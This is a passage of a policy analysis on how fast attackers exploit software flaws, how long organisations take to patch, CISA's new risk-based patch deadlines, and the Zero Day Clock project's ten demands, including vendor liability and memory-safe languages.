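For the slow organisation, nearly all the harm comes from attacks starting on day 5 instead of day 60. Starting on day 1 instead of day 5 adds only four days of exposure, about a tenth. The fast organisation is exposed only if attacks begin before day 3.

The slow organisation would also gain much more from patching sooner than it loses to faster attackers. If attacks began on day 1 instead of day 5, it would be exposed for four more days. Patching on day 14 instead of day 43 would reduce its exposure by 29 days in either case.

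Patching quickly helps less with zero-days. If attackers start a week before disclosure, when there is no patch, an organisation that patches on day 43 is exposed for 50 days and one that patches on day 3 is exposed for 10. Neither could have avoided the first seven. In VulnCheck's figures for the first half of 2026, 39% of exploited flaws were attacked within 31 days of publication, so patching on day 43 is too late for at least that share. Patching on day 3 is too late for at least the 23% attacked by publication day.

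An exposed organisation may not be broken into, because the first attack may hit someone else. The danger of each exposed day depends on how many organisations attackers can reach, and AI agents like those in the PaperCut campaign can increase that number.

### How long patching takes

Verizon studied more than 13,000 organisations and found that they fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier, CyberScoop reports. The median time to fix a flaw rose from 32 days to 43. Verizon seems to count from the day a scan detects the flaw, so the time since disclosure may be longer.

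Exploitation was also the most common way into a victim's network and accounted for 31% of breaches, according to Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026). Faster patching could not have prevented all of these, since some will have involved zero-days. The AI models of 2026 cannot explain the slowdown either, because Verizon's data end in October 2025, as CPO Magazine points out.

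Organisations probably patched at least as many flaws as before. Tenable reports that the number of catalogued flaws they had to patch rose by nearly 50%, so the share they fixed could fall even if the number they fixed didn't. An organisation that fixed 38 of 100 flaws one year and 39 of 150 the next would have fixed one more flaw, but its share would have dropped from 38% to 26%.

Qualys, a security company that gave Verizon more than a billion patching records, found a similar pattern. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that 35% of cases, each being one flaw on one machine, were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% in 2024. The number of cases grew from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years, though some of that growth may be because Qualys was scanning more machines.

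Qualys' median time from detection to fix stayed at nine days, compared with Verizon's 43, probably because the two measure different things. Qualys counts each machine separately, whereas "fully patched" suggests that Verizon measures the time until an organisation has patched its last machine. A company that patches 90 laptops by day 9 and its last ten servers on day 43 would fit both figures. Qualys' median may also leave out machines that nobody has fixed yet, which would make it too low.

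Abbasi concludes that manual patching has reached its limit and recommends automated patching, which Qualys sells. His data support the idea of a limit. They also show that some organisations patch flaws before CISA adds them to its catalogue. These organisations closed 63.7 million cases this way in 2025, 30% more than the year before, but the share of all cases closed this early fell from 16.6% to 12.1%.

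### What takes the time

An organisation can only patch software it knows it has. PHP, a programming language behind up to 70% of websites, is often part of other software, so administrators may not realise they have it. When PHP's maintainers released patches for two critical flaws on 21 October 2026, federal agencies had to find the affected programs, coordinate with contractors and hosting companies, and check that the updates had reached the right machines, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Sets Oct. 29 Deadline for Federal Agencies to Fix Critical PHP*.

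Some of those machines may have had PHP versions too old to receive a patch. Their owners would first have had to move to a newer version, which can stop older applications from working. ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed* quotes Ramy Rahman of the security company ArmorCode, who expected this to be the biggest difficulty.

Testing takes time even when the patch fits. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2021) says that organisations struggle to find time to test and install patches across complex systems. They have reason to test. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* reports that Microsoft recently paused its monthly updates for some Dell computers because of poor performance.

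Sometimes it isn't clear who should install a patch. A department may own an application while a contractor runs the server and another company maintains the database. ITPro also reports that, before a breach at the FBI, a contractor apparently failed to install a patch that would have secured Oracle's PeopleSoft software.

Other systems are hard to stop. An employee can restart a laptop over lunch, but a factory or hospital may have to wait weeks for a planned shutdown to install a patch. In November 2026 CISA listed three exploited flaws in Danfoss refrigeration controllers, two of them with identifiers from 2023. An owner who restarts one of these controllers has to keep the goods cold in the meantime.

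### CISA's three-day deadline

On 10 June 2026 CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which tells federal civilian agencies how quickly to fix each flaw. *BOD 26-04* (2026) cites AI as one reason for the change, saying that attackers' use of it "may further narrow" the time between a patch's release and the flaw's exploitation.

CISA had previously relied heavily on severity. CISA's *Remediate Vulnerabilities for Internet Accessible Systems* recommended fixing critical flaws within 15 days of detection and high-severity flaws within 30. Flaws in the catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities had their own deadlines. The new directive replaces both sets of rules with four yes-or-no questions:

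- Can outsiders reach the system from a public network such as the internet?
- Is the flaw in CISA's catalogue?
- Can attackers reliably automate the whole process of exploiting it?
- Does exploiting it give them total control, or only partial control?

CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* sets out all 16 combinations of answers, which reduce to these:

| Questions answered "yes" | Deadline |
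|---|---|
| Any three, or all four | 3 days |
| In the catalogue, alone or with one other | 14 days |
| Reachable, and either automatable or total control | 14 days |
| Reachable only | 60 days |
| Automatable, with or without total control | 60 days |
| Total control only, or none | Next major upgrade |

If a flaw with a three-day deadline is in the catalogue and gives an attacker total control, the agency must also check whether someone has already broken in.

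A flaw with a modest severity score can therefore be urgent. One flaw that CISA listed on 25 November lets attackers upload files to Mitel's MiCollab conferencing software. It scored below 6 out of 10, according to Infobae's *Estados Unidos alertó por 10 fallas que hackers ya explotan en comunicaciones* (2026), but agencies had three days to fix it. Two flaws in the same product can also have different deadlines. At the end of October, CISA gave agencies three days to fix one flaw in Ivanti's Connect Secure and 14 days to fix another, although attackers had used them together, according to Help Net Security's *CISA to federal agencies* (2026).

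When CISA tested the rules on one agency's flaws, 1% needed a fix within three days, while more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, said CISA had decided against a 24-hour deadline because it thought agencies could meet a three-day one, according to Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026). Federal deadlines had averaged two to three weeks, although CISA had already set shorter ones in urgent cases, such as the BeyondTrust flaw in February.

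### Is three days too short or too long?

Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's catalogue, welcomed the clearer rules but doubted that more than a hundred agencies could patch so quickly. He also expected three-day deadlines to be common, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. They have been common for catalogued flaws, applying to 11 of 17 recent entries in 0dayNews' *CISA KEV remediation deadlines*, a tracker that copies CISA's dates. This is compatible with CISA's 1% figure because few of the flaws on an agency's systems are in the catalogue.

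FedRAMP (2026), the federal programme that certifies cloud services, says agencies have until 7 December 2026 to start meeting the full set of deadlines. Beardsley's doubt is therefore still largely untested.

The patching company Automox explains that CISA treats a system as reachable from the internet unless the agency can show that it isn't. Agencies with poor records of their own systems may therefore face more three-day deadlines.

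Investigating possible break-ins also takes time. Under CISA's guidance, agencies collect evidence within the first 24 hours, before they apply critical patches, and finish a report within 72 hours, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA releases binding operational directive on prioritizing security updates based on risk*. Skipping this step would be risky because a patch doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside. In the Ivanti attacks, intruders also evaded the vendor's tool for detecting tampering.

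*CISA BOD 26-04*, from Action1, another company that sells patching software, suggests that three days may be too long. If attacks begin on day 1, an agency that patches on day 3 is exposed for two days. But the delay before the three days start can be longer. Cisco announced a critical flaw in its Expressway communication gateways on 21 October, and CISA listed it on 20 November with a deadline of 23 November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Cisco Expressway Flaw Exploited in Attacks*. An agency that waited for the listing could patch 33 days after the announcement and still meet the deadline.

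The full rules should reduce such delays. The Expressway flaw gives attackers total control, so an agency with an internet-facing device would have at most 14 days to fix it even if the catalogue didn't list it. An unlisted flaw can also have a three-day deadline if it meets the other three conditions. That partly answers the law firm Wiley, which objects in Mondaq's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* that CISA doesn't address flaws that are exploited before they enter the catalogue. Wiley has a stronger objection that the guidance doesn't cover flaws for which no patch exists.

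CISA accepts that the directive demands less for systems deep inside a network. CISA argues that intruders there mostly use stolen passwords and weak settings, which patches don't fix, according to Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to “patch smarter”* (2026).

### When no patch can arrive in time

An organisation can also protect itself by blocking the attack, for as long as the block works. If attacks begin on day 5 and the organisation can't patch until day 43, a fully effective block installed on day 4 would prevent all 38 days of exposure.

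The quickest way to block an attack is often to add a filtering rule in front of the vulnerable system. For the Expressway flaw, the Russian security company F6 advised customers who couldn't patch to close two network ports to everyone except their own trusted devices. For websites, a web application firewall inspects incoming requests and rejects those that look like attacks, but attackers can often disguise their requests to avoid detection. CISA said only that such a firewall "may provide some protection" against the PHP flaws.

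These rules also have to be in place very early. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempts to exploit the PHP flaws in the hours before their announcement and hundreds of thousands within two hours after it. Those numbers don't show how many attacks the filters stopped. The security company CrowdStrike had seen no successful exploitation by 23 October. But the attacks might have failed even without filters because, as CrowdStrike pointed out, attackers had to adapt their code to each target's PHP version and applications.

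Taking a system off the internet is more reliable, because outsiders can no longer reach it directly. CISA recommended this for PHP systems that their owners couldn't patch. A shop can't take its website offline for six weeks, but many organisations have administration pages and remote-access services that never needed to be public. Tenable's *How CISA BOD 26-04 redefines vulnerability management metrics for security leaders* calculates that taking a system off the public internet can move 76.7% of its flaws to longer patching deadlines. That figure doesn't measure how many attacks the change would prevent.

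Flaws that are in the catalogue, can be exploited automatically and give total control keep their three-day deadline even on internal systems. This is sensible because intruders can reach internal systems through exposed ones. In the Expressway attacks F6 investigated, they broke into two internet-facing devices and used one to reach two more on the internal network.

Automatic updates shorten the wait for a patch. BeyondTrust saw its flaw exploited only on self-hosted systems, not on the hosted ones it had patched before disclosure. That is some evidence that automatic updates work, though the two groups of customers may also have differed in other ways. Qualys' *How to Meet a 3-Day Remediation SLA* (2026) reports that most high-risk cases are on less critical machines that suit automated patching. Automating those would leave staff more time for servers that need careful testing. The main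 danger is that a faulty update can reach every machine at once, so it is safer to start with a small group.

Some organisations run their applications as copies of a standard package, or image. They can patch the image once and replace all the copies, rather than repairing each one. This also deletes any malicious programs in the old copies, but it doesn't cancel passwords that an intruder has stolen. Standard images also help attackers. CrowdStrike warned that attackers could write a reliable PHP exploit for a widely used image, and that exploit would work against everyone who runs the image.

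### Less time for vendors

Researchers who find flaws are also giving vendors less time to fix them. Google's Project Zero now publishes the details of a flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not a patch exists, and will reduce this to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028, according to Help Net Security. Vendors warned that a sudden change would expose unfixed flaws to attackers, push vendors to fix the flaws Project Zero reports ahead of more serious ones, and lead some to stop trying, which is partly why the team is phasing in the shorter deadlines. Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero says that volunteer projects fixed every flaw the team reported to them in 2026 within 30 days, apart from one that took 31. This doesn't show that makers of large commercial products can do the same. Anthropic will also give vendors 30 days for serious flaws from January 2027, but it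 will agree a separate timetable for software that is hard to update, such as that in critical infrastructure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. If a vendor misses Project Zero's deadline, attackers can use the published details while customers still have no patch.

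## What does the project ask governments and software makers to do?

The Zero Day Clock asks for ten changes, several of which aim to make software safer before anyone attacks it. The European Union has adopted part of what the project wants, while the US government has moved away from it. The demands make sense whether attackers take a day or a month to exploit a new flaw, except for the calls to replace patching with rebuilding and to loosen rules that slow defenders down.

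### The ten demands

Zero Day Clock's *Call to Action* asks governments, software makers and their customers to:

1. Make vendors legally liable for shipping insecure products.
2. Build security into platforms and switch it on by default. When Google Cloud did this with some controls, 99.5% of customers left them on.
3. Build systems that owners can wipe and rebuild instead of patching. Google tries to be able to rebuild any machine within a couple of hours.
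4. Require memory-safe programming languages for new code in critical infrastructure.
5. Make AI security tools free and open to every defender.
6. Rewrite rules that slow defenders down, and give legal protection to automated defences.
7. Bring security researchers into lawmaking.
8. Adopt "zero trust", in which systems check every request for access, even from inside the network.
9. Treat cyberattacks as a geopolitical problem.
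10. Raise private and public money to protect hospitals, schools and local governments. The project's model is Craig Newmark, the founder of Craigslist, who has committed over $100 million.

### The case for liability

When a company sells insecure software, its customers bear most of the cost of an attack, so the company has little reason to spend more on security. The Cambridge professor Ross Anderson made this argument in 2001, and Zero Day Clock compares the problem to a factory polluting a river that other people drink from.

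Buyers usually can't recognise safer products, so they can't reward them. Woods (2023), in *Lemons and Liability*, imagines one vendor that spends $200,000 on a product, including security reviews and rewards for people who report flaws, and another that spends $100,000 and does neither. If buyers see no difference and pay the same price, the careful vendor earns $100,000 less.

The project also quotes Bruce Schneier's claim that no industry in 150 years has improved safety or security until a government forced it to. Taken literally, this is wrong. The project's own page describes Google Cloud switching on its security controls and Microsoft starting to rewrite parts of Windows in a safer language, and no law made either company do so.

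The weaker claim, that voluntary effort doesn't reach a whole industry, is easier to defend. More than 280 companies signed CISA's Secure by Design pledge to build safer products, but only about 21 (7.5%) had given any update on their progress, according to Resilient Cyber. Three quarters of those 21 were security companies. The companies that gave no update may still have improved. Lauren Zabierek and Bob Lord, who led the programme, have since started their own software safety organisation (DiMolfetta, 2026).

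### Objections to liability

One objection is that even careful programmers miss flaws. Robert Thau, a reader commenting on Schneier's *On Software Liabilities* (2024), points out that a developer can understand a type of flaw and still not be able to detect every instance of it. Provos (2026), in *The day after the zero-days*, writes that a flaw in code he added to the OpenBSD operating system in 1998 remained for 27 years, even though OpenBSD's code gets unusually close review.

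Techdirt's *Move Over, Software Developers* (2023) objects that liability would let the US government dictate how people write code, and doubts that this is constitutional. A safe harbour could help by protecting companies that follow agreed good practice from liability, but the Shostack + Friends Blog expects a "bruising fight" over who qualifies, including whether companies that still write new code in languages without memory safety should.

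Small firms and volunteers have the most to fear from a lawsuit. A large vendor can raise its prices to cover the risk, which isn't possible for a volunteer who gives software away.

### What EU law already requires

Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), software counts as a product, and its makers are liable for defects in products that go on sale from 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A missing security update can make the maker liable, and a hacker's part in causing the damage doesn't reduce the maker's liability.

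The directive exempts open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. The exemption was meant to avoid hampering innovation or research, according to the 2022 proposal, which EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* reproduces. A company that builds such software into a commercial product can still be liable for it. Small firms get less protection. A manufacturer that uses a small firm's component can agree by contract not to reclaim compensation from that firm, but an injured person can still sue the firm directly.

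A vendor can also escape liability by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time was not enough to discover the defect. This defence will be harder to use as AI tools make old flaws easier to find.

The directive covers much less than the project wants. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damaged property or destroyed data. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) notes that the directive excludes purely financial losses and most software sold only to businesses. A family could claim for photos lost because of a defective program, but a company could not claim for trade secrets lost through a flaw in its remote-access software.

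EU countries must also pass their own laws to put the directive into effect. Germany published its law on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). In Britain, the Law Commission has proposed similar rules and is taking comments until 14 January 2027.

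The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security duties for makers of digital products. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns of attacks on a flaw in its product has had to warn the authorities within 24 hours and send a fuller notice within 72 hours. It must also send a final report within 14 days after a fix or workaround is available, according to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026). These reporting duties cover products already on the market. They apply only to flaws that are known to have been attacked, according to Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* (2026).

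The Act's main security requirements start on 11 December 2027, when the reporting duties also extend to open-source stewards, the organisations that support open-source projects. Small manufacturers get no general exemption, according to Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act’s Reporting Started Last Friday, September 11* (2026). The Act could also make claims under the directive easier, because courts presume a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the damage in question.

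The new reports could improve measurements of the time to exploit, because they should help establish when a manufacturer learned of an attack. But the reports go to national response teams and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, so outside researchers will benefit only if those bodies release the dates.

### The United States

In 2023 the Biden administration proposed making companies liable if they fail to take "reasonable precautions" to secure their software. The proposal was part of a strategy with no legal force (Alston & Bird, 2023). The Trump administration has since reversed plans for stricter security requirements on companies that sell software to the government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Analyzing "President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America"* (2026).

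The White House's *President Trump’s Cyber Strategy for America* (2026) promises to "address liability", but in a sentence about reducing the burden of regulation, which suggests protecting companies rather than allowing new claims against them. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said in March that the government did not want to shift blame onto industry, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump’s Cyber Strategy Prioritizes Protection Against ‘Foreign Adversaries’* (2026). In April he called for a long extension of a 2015 law that protects companies from liability when they share information about threats, according to Capelouto's *White House cyber director says more digital executive orders coming ‘soon’* (2026). Geller's *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government* (2026) reports that he is leaving after clashes over AI security.

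The R Street Institute supports the lighter approach in its *Statement responding to the Trump administration’s new National Cybersecurity Strategy*, arguing that more compliance rules don't necessarily improve security. This argument is stronger against checklists than against liability, because liability can leave a company free to decide how to make its product safe.

### Memory-safe languages

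Programs in C and C++ can read or write parts of memory they shouldn't, and attackers can use these errors to take control. Languages such as Rust prevent most of them. The project says memory errors cause about 70% of critical flaws in large C and C++ codebases. Microsoft published a similar figure for its own products in 2019, as did the developers of Google's Chrome browser for its serious flaws in 2020. The project's figure covers only large C and C++ codebases, although Tom's Hardware reported it as 70% of all vulnerabilities.

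The best evidence that changing languages works comes from Android. Google reported that memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20% in 2025, as its programmers wrote more of their new code in memory-safe languages and left most of the old code in place. Google says this worked because new code contains more of these flaws than code that has been in use for years, which supports the project's decision to ask for safe languages only in new code.

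Old code is still a problem. The project cites an estimate that 20 to 40 billion lines of memory-unsafe code are in use across the industry. Microsoft has rewritten 188,000 lines of Windows code in Rust, which is less than 0.001 per cent of that total. AI searches are also finding serious flaws that had survived for decades, so old code may be less safe than Android's experience suggests.

Memory-safe languages also wouldn't prevent many of the flaws that attackers use, such as those in WordPress plugins. These plugins are mostly written in PHP, which already manages memory for the programmer.

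### Open AI tools

The project argues that attackers share their tools freely while companies sell the best defensive AI under six-figure contracts. Defenders could make good use of such tools because they can give the AI their own logs and source code, which attackers usually lack. But at a congressional hearing in June 2026, Representative Andy Ogles said that the most advanced AI model had gone to only roughly 50 large companies because it was too dangerous to release publicly (Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*).

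Open tools also help attackers. The operator of the PaperCut campaign, for example, used an open-weight model. The Clock reminded Allan Friedman, who formerly worked on software security for the US government, of "HD Moore's Law", an idea from about fifteen years ago. It holds that the power of casual attackers grows as fast as that of Metasploit, a free program for testing defences.

An open tool that writes exploits helps both attackers and defenders, while one that searches a company's logs for intruders mainly helps the company. Governments could also pay for hospitals and schools to use restricted models without releasing those models to everyone. The project's demand doesn't require the open-source Mythos that Tom's Hardware imagined. Restricting a model helps for only a limited time, since open models usually catch up within months.

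The US government is trying a more controlled form of sharing. Its Gold Eagle initiative uses advanced AI models to analyse software flaws and sends the most important findings to government and industry. But the government hasn't said which infrastructure operators will receive the findings, according to Mondaq's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative For Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination*.

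Brian Martin, a critic of the Clock, responded to its demand for openness with "You first!" He wanted the project to publish all its raw data.

### How people received the call

Friedman was impressed by the project and called its demands "solid, though sadly nothing terribly new". Chris Hughes, a signatory who writes the Resilient Cyber newsletter, thought the most important demand was to involve researchers in lawmaking. Researchers are already involved to some extent. Another signatory, Jack Cable, testified at the June hearing, and the Hacking Policy Council has commented on the EU's reporting rules, according to *Advocacy and Activism*, a list kept by the disclose.io project.

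Many signatories sell security products and could gain from public alarm. Some quotations on Zero Day Clock's page read like advertisements. The one from the head of RunSafe Security ends "We eliminate classes of vulns." The demand for open tools includes a quotation from Loris Degioanni of Sysdig, where the Clock's founder also works.

These interests are a reason to check the claims, but they don't make them false. Some of the demands go against the interests of security companies. Vendor liability could apply to their own products, including the firewalls that attackers often target, and customers would need fewer security products if other software were safe by default. Other signatories are customers of the security industry, including security chiefs at Munich Re, Red Bull and Zeiss.

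### Which demands depend on a one-day gap?

Liability, secure defaults and memory-safe languages should all reduce the number of flaws that reach customers, which helps no matter how quickly attackers exploit the rest. In a reply to Friedman, Josh Bressers said the share of flaws that attackers exploit had stayed around 1%, and Doug Levin answered that the number of published flaws had grown considerably. If the share holds steady while the total grows, attackers are exploiting more flaws.

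The length of the gap affects who should pay. Under the EU directive, a court can reduce compensation if the injured person was partly at fault. A vendor could reasonably blame a customer who ignored a patch for six months, but could hardly blame one who was attacked the day after the patch came out.

Zero trust limits what intruders can reach whether they use a new flaw or a stolen password, so the case for it doesn't depend on flaws being exploited within a day. Neither do the demands for funding, for researchers in lawmaking and for a geopolitical response. The case for open AI tools depends on how much AI helps attackers and defenders, which the average time to exploit doesn't measure.

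The demand to rebuild instead of patching depends much more on how quickly attackers exploit flaws. The project argues that patching was designed for a time when exploitation took months. But most of the exploited flaws in VulnCheck's data for early 2026 had no known attack in their first month, so patching them within a month would have been soon enough. Rebuilding also can't replace patching, because a machine rebuilt from an unpatched copy has the same flaw. Rebuilding is useful for recovering from a break-in, however long the attackers waited.

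The project also cites speed in calling for faster regulation, but the Clock measures the wrong interval to support that demand. The project objects to human oversight under the EU's AI Act and to compliance rules for banks and essential services, but gives no example of these rules delaying a response to an attack. It also cites "Stop the Clock", a July 2025 letter in which 49 business leaders complained that unclear rules were holding back the use of AI. Tom's Hardware mistook the letter for an EU measure. The EU's new reporting platform is a better example of a system built for human speed, because manufacturers must fill in a web form for each report.

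Even if attacks begin within a day of disclosure, a person usually has time to approve a response. The speed of a break-in is a better argument for automating defence, because the AI agents in the PaperCut campaign broke into some organisations too fast for anyone to approve each defensive step. But an automated defence that fast could also shut down a hospital's systems by mistake, so there is a case for limiting what it may do without human approval.
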